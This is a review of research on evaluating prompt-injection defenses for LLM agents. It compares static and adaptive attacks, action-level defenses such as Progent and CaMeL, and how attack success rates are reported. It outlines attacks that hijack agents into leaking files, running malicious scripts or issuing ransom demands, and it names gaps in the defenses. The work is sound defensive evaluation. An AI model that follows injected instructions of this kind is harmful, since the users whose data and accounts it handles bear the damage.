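However, when a defense does much worse in a re-test than its developers reported, adaptive attacks don't always explain the whole difference. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) re-tested StruQ in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. StruQ's developers had reported a success score of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a gradient-based attack, but they had measured it mainly with a single injected request. When Jia and colleagues ran the same kind of attack, unadapted, with many different requests, it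 scored 0.80 on one benchmark. Adapting the attack to StruQ raised the score to 1.00. The narrowness of the original test therefore accounted for most of the difference, and adaptation for only about a fifth. For SecAlign, the corresponding scores were 0, 0.24 and 0.46, so varying the requests and adapting the attack mattered about equally.

Jia and colleagues also report a case in which an adaptive attack did worse than the original. Their adapted version of a simple handwritten attack scored 0.04 against SecAlign, slightly below the original's 0.06, perhaps because it was about twice as long and the model handled the extra text poorly. Adapting worked much better against Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for unusual patterns inside the model. On one benchmark, the detector caught every ordinary attack but missed 96 percent of the adaptive ones.

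The gap that He and colleagues measured was smaller than the one in the table. They ran static and adaptive attacks against defenses from the same four families and recorded the highest success rate for each defense. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7 percent under static attacks to 41.8 percent under adaptive ones, and on Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 points. Even these gaps are hard to interpret, because they measured the static rates on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. This saved computing time but probably made the gap look bigger than it would have been on the full set.

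The strength of the attacker explains much of the remaining variation. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5 as the attacking model, the success rate of their all-purpose injections rose from 10.7 to 45.2 percent against Qwen3-4B, and from 0.4 to 4.7 percent against GPT-5. Success also depended on the agent's task. Their search program did best in AgentDojo's Slack setting, where it succeeded about 67 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B. Agents doing office tasks were the hardest to hijack.

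The same thing happens with models from late 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents and gave it up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios. With three older Gemini models as the attacking agents, it succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model in the test, in almost none of the scenarios within 150 queries. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. Three Chinese models with downloadable weights failed in 99 of the 100 scenarios.

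Those rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against Google's products, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. They also counted any unrequested action as a success, even a harmless one, so the models got no credit for recognizing that an action was dangerous. In a separate test on AgentDojo, an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, kept its normal protections. A version of their attacker running on a weaker model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

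Good results on public contests can mislead. Recent Gemini models fail on less than 1 percent of the injections that people devised in one large contest. But those people were working against earlier models, so replaying their attacks against a new one is a static test.

### Defenses that come with adaptive tests

Some developers now report adaptive attacks on their own defenses. He and colleagues trained a model called RETA to check that each action follows from the user's request. They ran six kinds of adaptive attack against it, all with access only to outputs, and none succeeded more than 10 percent of the time. The average success rates for two underlying models were 2.92 and 3.75 percent.

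*MINE* (2026), which presents a document filter, reports that an attacker who knew the whole algorithm and its settings succeeded 4.76 percent of the time on one data set and 23.20 percent on another. The test used one attack design per data set, so it examined the effect of knowing the defense more than the effect of persistence. *SecPO* (2026) includes two attacks that need access to the model's internals, which is more than its stated threat model allows. The first succeeded 5.8 percent of the time, down from 8.7 percent with the training method SecPO replaces, and the second succeeded 10.6 percent of the time, up from 9.7 percent. The 5.8 percent figure comes from the same gradient method that Hofer and colleagues found unstable.

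*The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies a defense for groups of AI agents that handle medical cases, and makes a more modest claim. An attacker who could rewrite the injected text up to five times succeeded in 54 to 84 percent of cases without the defense and in 27 to 35 percent with it. No hospital should rely on that alone, but the paper clearly reports that the protection is partial. The defense's developers also wrote attacks aimed at each step of its design, which succeeded only 3 to 14 percent of the time. The attacker who learned from failures therefore did better than the one who knew the design, but also had more tries.

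Other developers still test only with static attacks. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, report that their training method cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5 to 1.0 percent while lowering the agent's utility by only one point. They state that their threat model covers only attacks chosen independently of the model. But MetaSecAlign's developers reported a similarly low figure before the search program reached 96 percent, and a buyer can't tell from a static result whether RAISED would do better.

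All these figures come from the people who built the defenses. For image classifiers, developers' own adaptive tests were unreliable. Developers may stop when an attack fails, while an outsider who wants to break the defense has a reason to continue. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that continued for hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets it was guarding. The only defense that held was ordinary code that checked the model's output.

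### The argument and the objections to it

Proponents of adaptive testing argue that only adaptive tests count, because real attackers adapt and a defense must hold against the best attack anyone tries.

The first premise holds even if only one criminal is patient, as long as others can copy the result. How easily they can copy it depends on the model. Hofer and colleagues developed injections on three of AgentDojo's four settings and tried them on the fourth. The injections worked almost as well there against Qwen3-4B but not at all against GPT-5. Gradient-based injections developed on Qwen3-4B also succeeded less than 2 percent of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Copied attacks are therefore less of a threat to someone using a strong model than the premise suggests, but attacks developed directly against that model are still a threat.

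The second premise holds because the attacker chooses the method. As Jia and colleagues put it, the attacker wins if at least one attack succeeds. This standard is right for the email example, because nobody can recall the tax documents once they have been sent. It is too strict for an assistant whose worst failure is a misleading summary of product reviews. The operator of that assistant may care more about the average success rate of attacks than about the most effective one.

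A static test can still count against a defense, so the conclusion goes slightly too far. Jia and colleagues used only an existing attack against GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some instructions priority over others, and scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks. It does follow, however, that only an adaptive test can count in a defense's favor.

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Critics can object that this is unrealistic, but the successful attacks needed few queries. In the scenarios where the search program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defense. An attacker also wouldn't need to send the victim 46 emails, because they could test the attack on a personal account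 with the same product.

The objection has more force against stronger models. Kurakin and colleagues needed a capable attacking model and hundreds of queries to break a third of their scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. They also tailored each injection to a known task, whereas someone rehearsing on a personal account must guess what the victim will ask. A real attacker might therefore do considerably worse. That is a reason to report the attacker's budget and knowledge with the result, but it doesn't justify a test in which the attacker has no budget.

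A defense that fails against experts may still stop casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call useful but limited. This is a reasonable case for a cheap filter, provided the seller claims no more than that. But this benefit also needs testing. In their contest, 28.8 percent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43.7 percent against the same model with Spotlighting. The comparison is rough, because contestants may have applied what they learned in one challenge to the next. Still, most contestants were not experts, and Spotlighting did not visibly slow them down.

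The complaint that "adaptive" has no agreed stopping point is harder to answer. Jia and colleagues ask developers for a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks, which nobody can check. The budgets in the studies above range from five rewrites to 800 queries, yet all of these attacks are called adaptive. Stopping when further attempts find nothing new could end a test too soon. The search program that Nasr and colleagues used usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, and people then succeeded in the scenarios it had failed to break. A plateau may show only the limits of one attacker. Until the field agrees on a budget, a developer can at least set one before the test begins and report how the success rate grew as the attacker used it up.

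The remaining objection, that a failed attack may only show that the tester was weak, is true and well supported. Had Kurakin and colleagues used only their weaker attackers, Gemini 4 Argon would have had a nearly perfect record. Hofer and colleagues found that attacking models sometimes refuse because of their own safety training. About 47 percent of one model's runs ended in a refusal or a blank response, and 23 percent still did after the researchers had worked on the problem. A careless tester would have counted all of those runs as successes for the defense. Most human attempts fail too. Only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of contest submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, so a company that hired one or two testers for an afternoon might well have found nothing.

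Testers can guard against this by first running the same attacker, with the same budget, on the undefended model. If the attack fails there, its failure against the defended system is not evidence that the defense works. Using several attackers also helps. By pooling three attacking models, Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of the three found alone.

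Such checks are hard for outsiders because most teams that build adaptive attackers keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues could find only one open, reproducible attacker, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its normal protections. A buyer who wants to repeat a developer's test on a newer model will usually have to build an attacker first.

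## Defenses that enforce rules outside the model, and what counts as a guarantee

An action-level defense checks a model's actions before they run, so it can block an attack without recognizing the injection. Suppose an email assistant reads a stranger's message and then tries to send the tax documents to an outside address. Ordinary software compares the request with a fixed rule, such as "send files only to people in the address book", and blocks it. How persuasive the message was doesn't matter, because the software that applies the rule never reads the message.

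The same rule would let the documents go to a dishonest colleague in the address book, and it would stop the user from sending them to a new accountant. A useful rule has to fit the task, and the two best-known designs, Progent and CaMeL, approach this in different ways.

### Progent: permissions for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works through a longer version of the email case. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes a policy based on the user's request and the available tools. The policy is a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what details, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. At first, the policy allows only a search for Alice's email.

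Alice's list turns out to include summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. These tasks require more tools, so the policy-writing model proposes more rules. Progent then compares the old and new policies using a solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either by a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

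In the example, the user approves the expansion. When the agent later finds the user's Slack name, another update limits posting to that name. This update takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent follows it, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. The injection might also cause the policy-writing model to propose such a rule, but that would be an expansion, which needs approval.

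### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL splits the work between two models, as Willison had proposed earlier. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, for example by opening a bill, finding the amount and paying it. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values such as an amount or a date, but it cannot call tools. The steps are therefore fixed before the system reads any untrusted text. If the program has no step that sends files, an email with instructions to send the tax documents cannot add one.

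An outsider can still tamper with the values. If the program sends a file to whatever address an email contains, the outsider can supply that address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its origin and who may receive it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might require that a recipient's address come from the user.

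CaMeL can enforce stricter rules than Progent because it tracks where an address came from, while Progent checks only the address itself. But CaMeL is harder to adopt. Developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use it, whereas they can place Progent between the agent and its tools. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers found that it used nearly three times the usual number of tokens.

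### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People use the word "guarantee" for a mathematical proof, a fixed rule in ordinary code, and a good test result, though each assures a buyer of something different.

A proof shows that a stated property holds whenever its assumptions do. Progent's property is monotonic confinement, which means that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval. Each automatic update either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged, so no series of them can enlarge it. The proof doesn't cover whether the first policy was sensible, whether the person approving an expansion understood it, or whether an attacker can do harm with the calls already allowed.

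*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a more ambitious property, called noninterference, for a small programming language in which every operation carries labels. Data labeled untrusted cannot affect results labeled trusted, and data labeled secret cannot affect results labeled public. Because a language model's answers are partly random, the theorem concerns the probabilities of the results. It does not cover what an observer could learn from a program's failure to finish. The proof is machine-checked and applies to the actual interpreter that runs the agent. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its developers call formalization a "crucial direction" for further work.

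Noninterference protects the agent only if the labels are correct. If a tool marks a stranger's web page as trusted, the agent is exposed even though the theorem still holds. The same happens if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request, since these systems normally trust whatever the user enters.

Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, as when a user asks it to pay a bill. For these, the language has an explicit step called endorsement, which treats an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues built an agent in the language and ran AgentDojo's banking attacks against it 1,296 times, and two succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The agent paid, and the proof remained valid. Without endorsement,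 the software blocks this attack, but the agent completes fewer of the 48 legitimate tasks (30 instead of 36 with one model, and 26 instead of 31 with another).

A fixed rule in ordinary code always gives the same answer to the same request, and no wording can make the code ignore the rule. Anyone relying on the rule must assume that it describes the harm correctly, that the code has no relevant bugs, and that every route to the outside passes through the code.

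The output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* is a rule of this kind. It blocks any answer that contains text from the developer's hidden instructions, which included three secrets. Set-ups with the filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The four defenses that relied on security instructions to the model lasted 49 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact matches. If an answer had disclosed a secret in altered form, both would have missed it. The attacks were also all direct, and Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells security testing. Still, the filter's task was manageable, since it only had to look for known text. A different defense combined a model-based classifier with a hard-coded input filter, whose rules had to anticipate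 every way of wording an attack. It broke after 39 rounds, sooner than any other defense.

A good test result covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Progent also comes with a proof, but its drop in attack success rate on AgentDojo, from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, is a test result of this kind. Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. Permissions could then grow at any step, so monotonic confinement gave no protection, and the 1.0 percent mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules.

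In the other settings, attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time when the first policy was frozen, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, so this much review may be practical. But the reviewer in the experiment was security-conscious by design, and a hurried user might give the agent unrestricted access to a highly sensitive tool, which this reviewer never did.

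### What the re-tests found

Narisetty and colleagues re-tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. A hand-made adaptive attack aimed at the policy-writing model succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The adaptive attack may have been weak, because the wording meant for the policy-writing model probably made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions.

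The test was small, with eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one setting, no attack worked even without a defense. The test included no attacks that used the model's internals and none limited to tools the policy already allowed. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, though some of that loss may come from having the same small model write the policies. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security products on this kind of defense, but they state these limits plainly and call the result preliminary.

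*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which a program revises each injection over six rounds using only a count of how often it succeeded. The table gives results for three of AgentDojo's four settings. "Attacks" is the adaptive attack success rate, and "tasks" is the share of legitimate tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | No defense: attacks | No defense: tasks | Progent: attacks | Progent: tasks | CaMeL: attacks | CaMeL: tasks |
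|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 66.7% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 63.2% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 0.3% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 89.5% | 4.6% | 78.9% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 70.2% | 0.5% | 63.2% | 0.5% | 40.4% |

CaMeL stopped all but 0.3 to 1.8 percent of attacks. The failures all came from the travel setting, where, as Garby and colleagues point out, AgentDojo can count an agent as hijacked when it only quotes a hotel review. Some of the failures may therefore be scoring errors.

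The table shows a loss of 25 to 51 percentage points, far more than the seven that CaMeL's developers reported. The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the developers used o3, a stronger model than some of those in the table, and Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks.

Garby and colleagues found that the policy checks account for much of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks. On the banking tasks, the checks cut completions from 32 to 18 of 48 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without the checks, compared with none in 588 with them. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks. In about two-thirds of the banking scenarios, the plan for the user's task would never include the action the attacker needed. Because the attacks were static, these results don't establish that an operator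 should drop the checks. An attacker who concentrated on tampering with values would gain more from their absence.

CaMeL and Progent both do much worse when the agent has to change its plan partway through a task. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, so *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all do. With each of four models, CaMeL let no attack through but also completed no tasks. *AgentDyn* attributes this to the program that CaMeL writes in advance, which can't adjust to what the agent finds. Progent held static attacks to 1.7 percent or less but completed only 3 to 25 percent of tasks, compared with 10 to 60 percent for undefended agents. These low attack rates are poor evidence of security, because an agent that gets almost nothing done is also unlikely to carry out an attack.

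Ma and colleagues ran Progent on the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini and got a worse result. Their adaptive attacks succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, and the agent completed 6.7 percent of its tasks when not under attack. They did not run CaMeL on these tasks because it would have needed extensive policies written for each setting.

A defense that copies the general idea of another may not work. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two such controls, one of them modeled on CaMeL, for agents that issue commands directly to a computer. Neither adaptation reduced attacks by an amount distinguishable from chance. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations, but a vendor's "CaMeL-style" product may also be an adaptation.

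### Whether rules are harder to defeat in kind

Some researchers hold that we can learn little about rules enforced outside the model from the failures of model-level defenses. An attacker can get past a detector just by finding wording it misses, but getting around a fixed rule requires reaching the goal through actions the rule allows or corrupting something the rule depends on.

Narisetty and colleagues object that action-level defenses earned their reputation on the same static tests that made other defenses look strong before they were broken, though they also think a fixed rule is plausibly harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their re-test. Three adaptive attacks on Progent raised the attack success rate only slightly, but its own developers ran those tests.

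Ma and colleagues tested both kinds of defense with the same attacker on the same models, and their results favor the first view. On GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attack raised its success rate against the detector PIGuard from 0 to 28.0 percent. Adaptation changed the rate against CaMeL by at most 0.3 percentage points on any of the five models, and raised it against Progent by at most 2.1 points. DRIFT, which restricts actions but also uses a model to judge suspicious instructions as the agent works, fell in between. Adaptation raised the attack's success rate against it from 2.6 to 6.4 percent on GPT-4o-mini.

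However, this attacker was weak. It had six rounds, while other studies have allowed hundreds of queries, and it was not told which defense it faced. It also practiced against a version of Progent with a different policy-writing model, so Ma and colleagues treat their figures for Progent as a minimum. The evidence supports a narrow form of the first view, in which the fixed parts of a defense resist reworded attacks, while the parts that rely on a model's judgment remain vulnerable to them. Progent has both kinds of parts, because its code enforces rules that a model writes.

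A larger budget will not help an attacker get past a correct rule that covers every route, but it may help them find a route that an incomplete rule misses. CaMeL's developers themselves demonstrated two side channels through which information escapes without passing the checks. By reading the code of CaMeL's interpreter, Garby and colleagues found further gaps that an attack trial could easily have missed. The label tracking misses some information that a program reveals by skipping a step, and it doesn't extend to the surrounding code that restarts a failed program. Also, when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the result counted as trusted.

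### Reviewing the policy, the assumptions and the code

Reviewers of an action-level defense should therefore examine how it works as well as how it scored. They should start with the policy, because the code will enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. This means reading the rules for a sample of real tasks and working out what an attacker could do without breaking any of them. If a model writes the rules, the sample should include rules it wrote after reading hostile text.

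Reviewers should also check what users see when the system asks for approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the rate fell to zero.

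Formal tools can help with this review but don't replace it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a step to CaMeL that checks each plan against formal properties before running it. It uses a language model to help extract those properties from policies written in ordinary English, so a person still has to confirm that the formal version matches what the policy's author intended.

The seller should state the defense's assumptions in writing, starting with which sources the system trusts and how it treats unlabeled data. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES, another label-tracking system, treats unlabeled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can undo the protection. Messages between agents need labels too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a case in which text planted in a database reaches the planning model of a separate email agent, even though CaMeL is designed to keep untrusted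 text away from that model. The seller should also list the harms the defense does not cover. For example, neither Progent nor CaMeL prevents an injection from producing a misleading summary, because no forbidden action takes place.

Reviewers need to confirm in the code that every tool call passes through the check. The version of Progent that is easiest to install sits between the agent and its external tools, so it can't control tools built into the agent. If the seller offers a proof, reviewers should check that the theorem matches the advertised claim and that the proved program is the one customers will run. Such a proof, like one in cryptography, covers only the property and the attacker specified in it.

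Attack trials are still necessary, but they should focus on what the rules don't secure: the model that writes the policy, the actions the policy allows, and the person who approves exceptions. For Progent, that means testing an attack that uses only permitted tools, which Narisetty and colleagues name as their next study.

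## What to measure and how to report it

Buyers usually see the result of an attack trial as a single attack success rate. An experiment published by CAISI in January 2025 shows how much that rate depends on the testers' choices. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked AgentDojo agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injections. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The team then developed new attacks against this model using a random sample of AgentDojo's office tasks, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time on office tasks the team had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, though the team had not designed them for those.

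The model was the same in both measurements, so a seller could truthfully have quoted either number.

CAISI also examined five injection tasks separately. In the mildest, the agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In another, it ran a malicious script. In the most serious, it sent the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleted the originals and emailed the user a ransom demand. The success rate averaged 57 percent but varied widely by task. The malicious script often succeeded, while the theft of files seldom did. Because all five tasks count equally toward the average, a defense that stopped only the harmless email could lower it by as much as 20 points without preventing any damage.

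Sellers should report a separate rate r for each kind of harm. A buyer who can put a cost c on each harm can then add up the products r × c to estimate the expected loss. The seller can't do this for the buyer, because a leaked file that ruins one customer may not harm another.

### Repeated attempts

CAISI also measured how much an attacker gains by trying again. When it repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

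Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.57 and k = 25, the formula gives almost exactly 100 percent, well above the 80 percent that CAISI measured. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues quote, are also lower than the formula predicts. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63.0 percent within 100. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts about 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100.

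The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average success rate for one attempt would be 5 percent. Ten attempts at each scenario would break about 33 percent of all scenarios, and 100 attempts would break nearly all of the vulnerable half, or almost 50 percent of the total. The results for one and ten attempts in this simplified example are close to those for Opus 4.5.

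When scenarios differ like this, applying the formula to the average rate gives an upper limit on how many of them an unchanged attack will break, on average, when repeated. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who revises the text after each failure, because their chances may improve as they learn. In both cases, a reader can't work out the result of 100 attempts from the result of one, so testers have to make the repeated attempts and publish the rate at each stage.

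Which success rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one company's tax documents will keep trying, so the company needs to know how likely it is that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. A criminal might instead send one email to each of 10,000 people who use the same assistant. If each attempt has a 4.7 percent chance of success, the emails would hijack the assistant for about 470 of those people on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

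### What recent system cards report

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives separate attack success rates for different kinds of agent, different numbers of attempts, and tests with and without safeguards. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

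Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the test was that small, the safeguards made a difference in three scenarios, which could easily be chance. Developers should print the counts beside the percentages so that readers don't have to guess.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's later results, compares three models. Its graphical-interface figures are for a single attempt with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting.

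| Model | Graphical interface | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 can be 0, 7, 18, 79 or 80 percent, depending on the kind of agent, the number of attempts and the safeguards. Mythos Preview shows a large improvement on any of these tests. In the browser test without safeguards, only one of 148 attacks succeeded against it.

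In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But its scores on coding and computer-use tests fell between those of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's report, gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. Readers need to know whether that is a percentage of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a percentage of scenarios, fewer than one in 200 had a successful attack. If it is a percentage of attempts, there were 0.82 successful attacks per scenario on average, and as many as 82 percent of scenarios could have had at least one.

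*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, released in October 2026, a robustness of 99.99 percent against direct injections and 97.13 percent against indirect ones. The indirect figure comes from an analysis of OpenAI's system card by the research blog CellCog. About one indirect injection in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct injection in 10,000. For GPT-6 Luna, released at the same time, the indirect figure is 95.80 percent, or about one success in 24. If an attacker repeated the same indirect injections against Sol 100 times, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could range from about 3 percent, if the same few scenarios failed every time, to 95 percent, if all were equally vulnerable.

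### What zero successes can show

The true success rate of an attack can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If the true rate is p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5 percent, which is close to 3/n for large n.

AgentDojo has 629 attack cases, so if a defense stops all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/629, or about 0.5 percent. This is a good result, but if a defense did fail 0.5 percent of the time, an attacker would have roughly a 38 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3 percent. By this measure, Opus 5's zero in 129 can't be distinguished from Mythos Preview's one in 148.

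The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but AgentDojo's are not. Its 629 cases reuse the same 97 user tasks, and testers often run all of them with one style of attack. The true bound is therefore higher than 0.5 percent, but nobody can calculate how much higher without knowing how similar the cases are.

An upper bound on an attack's success rate also assumes that future attacks will be like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues' static attack failed in all of about 80 scenarios on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, which put the upper bound at about 4 percent. Their adaptive attack succeeded 75 percent of the time. The bound was valid only for the static attack, and a larger sample would not have changed that.

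### Many copies of one attack

A seller's claim that a product withstood thousands of attacks, or was trained on thousands, is impressive only if the attacks differ from one another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much they differ when an automated attacker produces them.

Researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and saved every injection that worked. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in three new ways. The most successful of these attacks beat the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 percent of cases and the other copy in 27.5 percent.

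Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the difference is 19 failures against 11 in only 40 tasks, which the team had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker model in two of the three other comparisons, but only by one or two tasks. In the third, which used the same two collections with a different training method, it produced the stronger model by one task. The evidence is too limited to show that a larger collection makes a model weaker, but it supports He and colleagues' more cautious conclusion that finding more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defense.

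The researchers think this happens because the programs keep rewording a few strategies. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a program can produce without changing its strategy. To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the successful injections by strategy and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. The researchers' own program, which earns a reward for successful attacks that use new strategies, reached about 0.60. A language model did much of the sorting and scoring, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference is large.

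Repetition also makes the upper bound on the attack success rate too low when no attack succeeds. If a defense stopped 7,132 independent attacks, the bound would be 0.04 percent, but it would be about 10 percent if those attacks amounted to only 30 independent ones. Testers should therefore report how many distinct strategies they tried and how they decided that two attacks were distinct.

### Results that don't carry over

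Even a varied set of attacks may come from a single benchmark. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs the same defenses on many benchmarks. The table gives attack success rates for some of them. SEP consists of general text tasks, and WASP consists of web pages. The PIArena columns show averages over 13 data sets for a fixed attack and an adaptive one.

| Defense | SEP | AgentDojo | WASP | PIArena, fixed | PIArena, adaptive |
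|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 42% | 37% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 3% | 7% | 38% | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 69% | 6% | 37% | 58% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 1% | 8% | 27% | 22% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 29% | 32% | 25% | 12% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 0% | 22% | 79% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% | 21% |

PromptArmor stopped most attacks on AgentDojo but did no better than no defense on WASP, so the AgentDojo result alone would mislead a buyer. PISanitizer did well on SEP but also failed on WASP. Some of this variation may come from the underlying models, since Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o for AgentDojo and the much smaller Qwen3-4B for SEP and their own data sets.

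Results also varied within PIArena, even though the model stayed the same. With PIGuard in place, the fixed attack never succeeded on short passages from one question-answering set, but it succeeded 72 percent of the time on long government reports. A company that wants an assistant to read long contracts would learn little from a test on short passages.

Simple attacks can be harder to stop than elaborate ones. PISanitizer let through 4 percent of the fixed attacks, which combine several known techniques, but 11 percent of plain requests that use none. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used 143,745 queries, some of them to 37 real applications, also found that simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones. The real applications were more vulnerable than the set-ups researchers normally use. Testers should therefore include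 plain requests and test the product as customers will use it.

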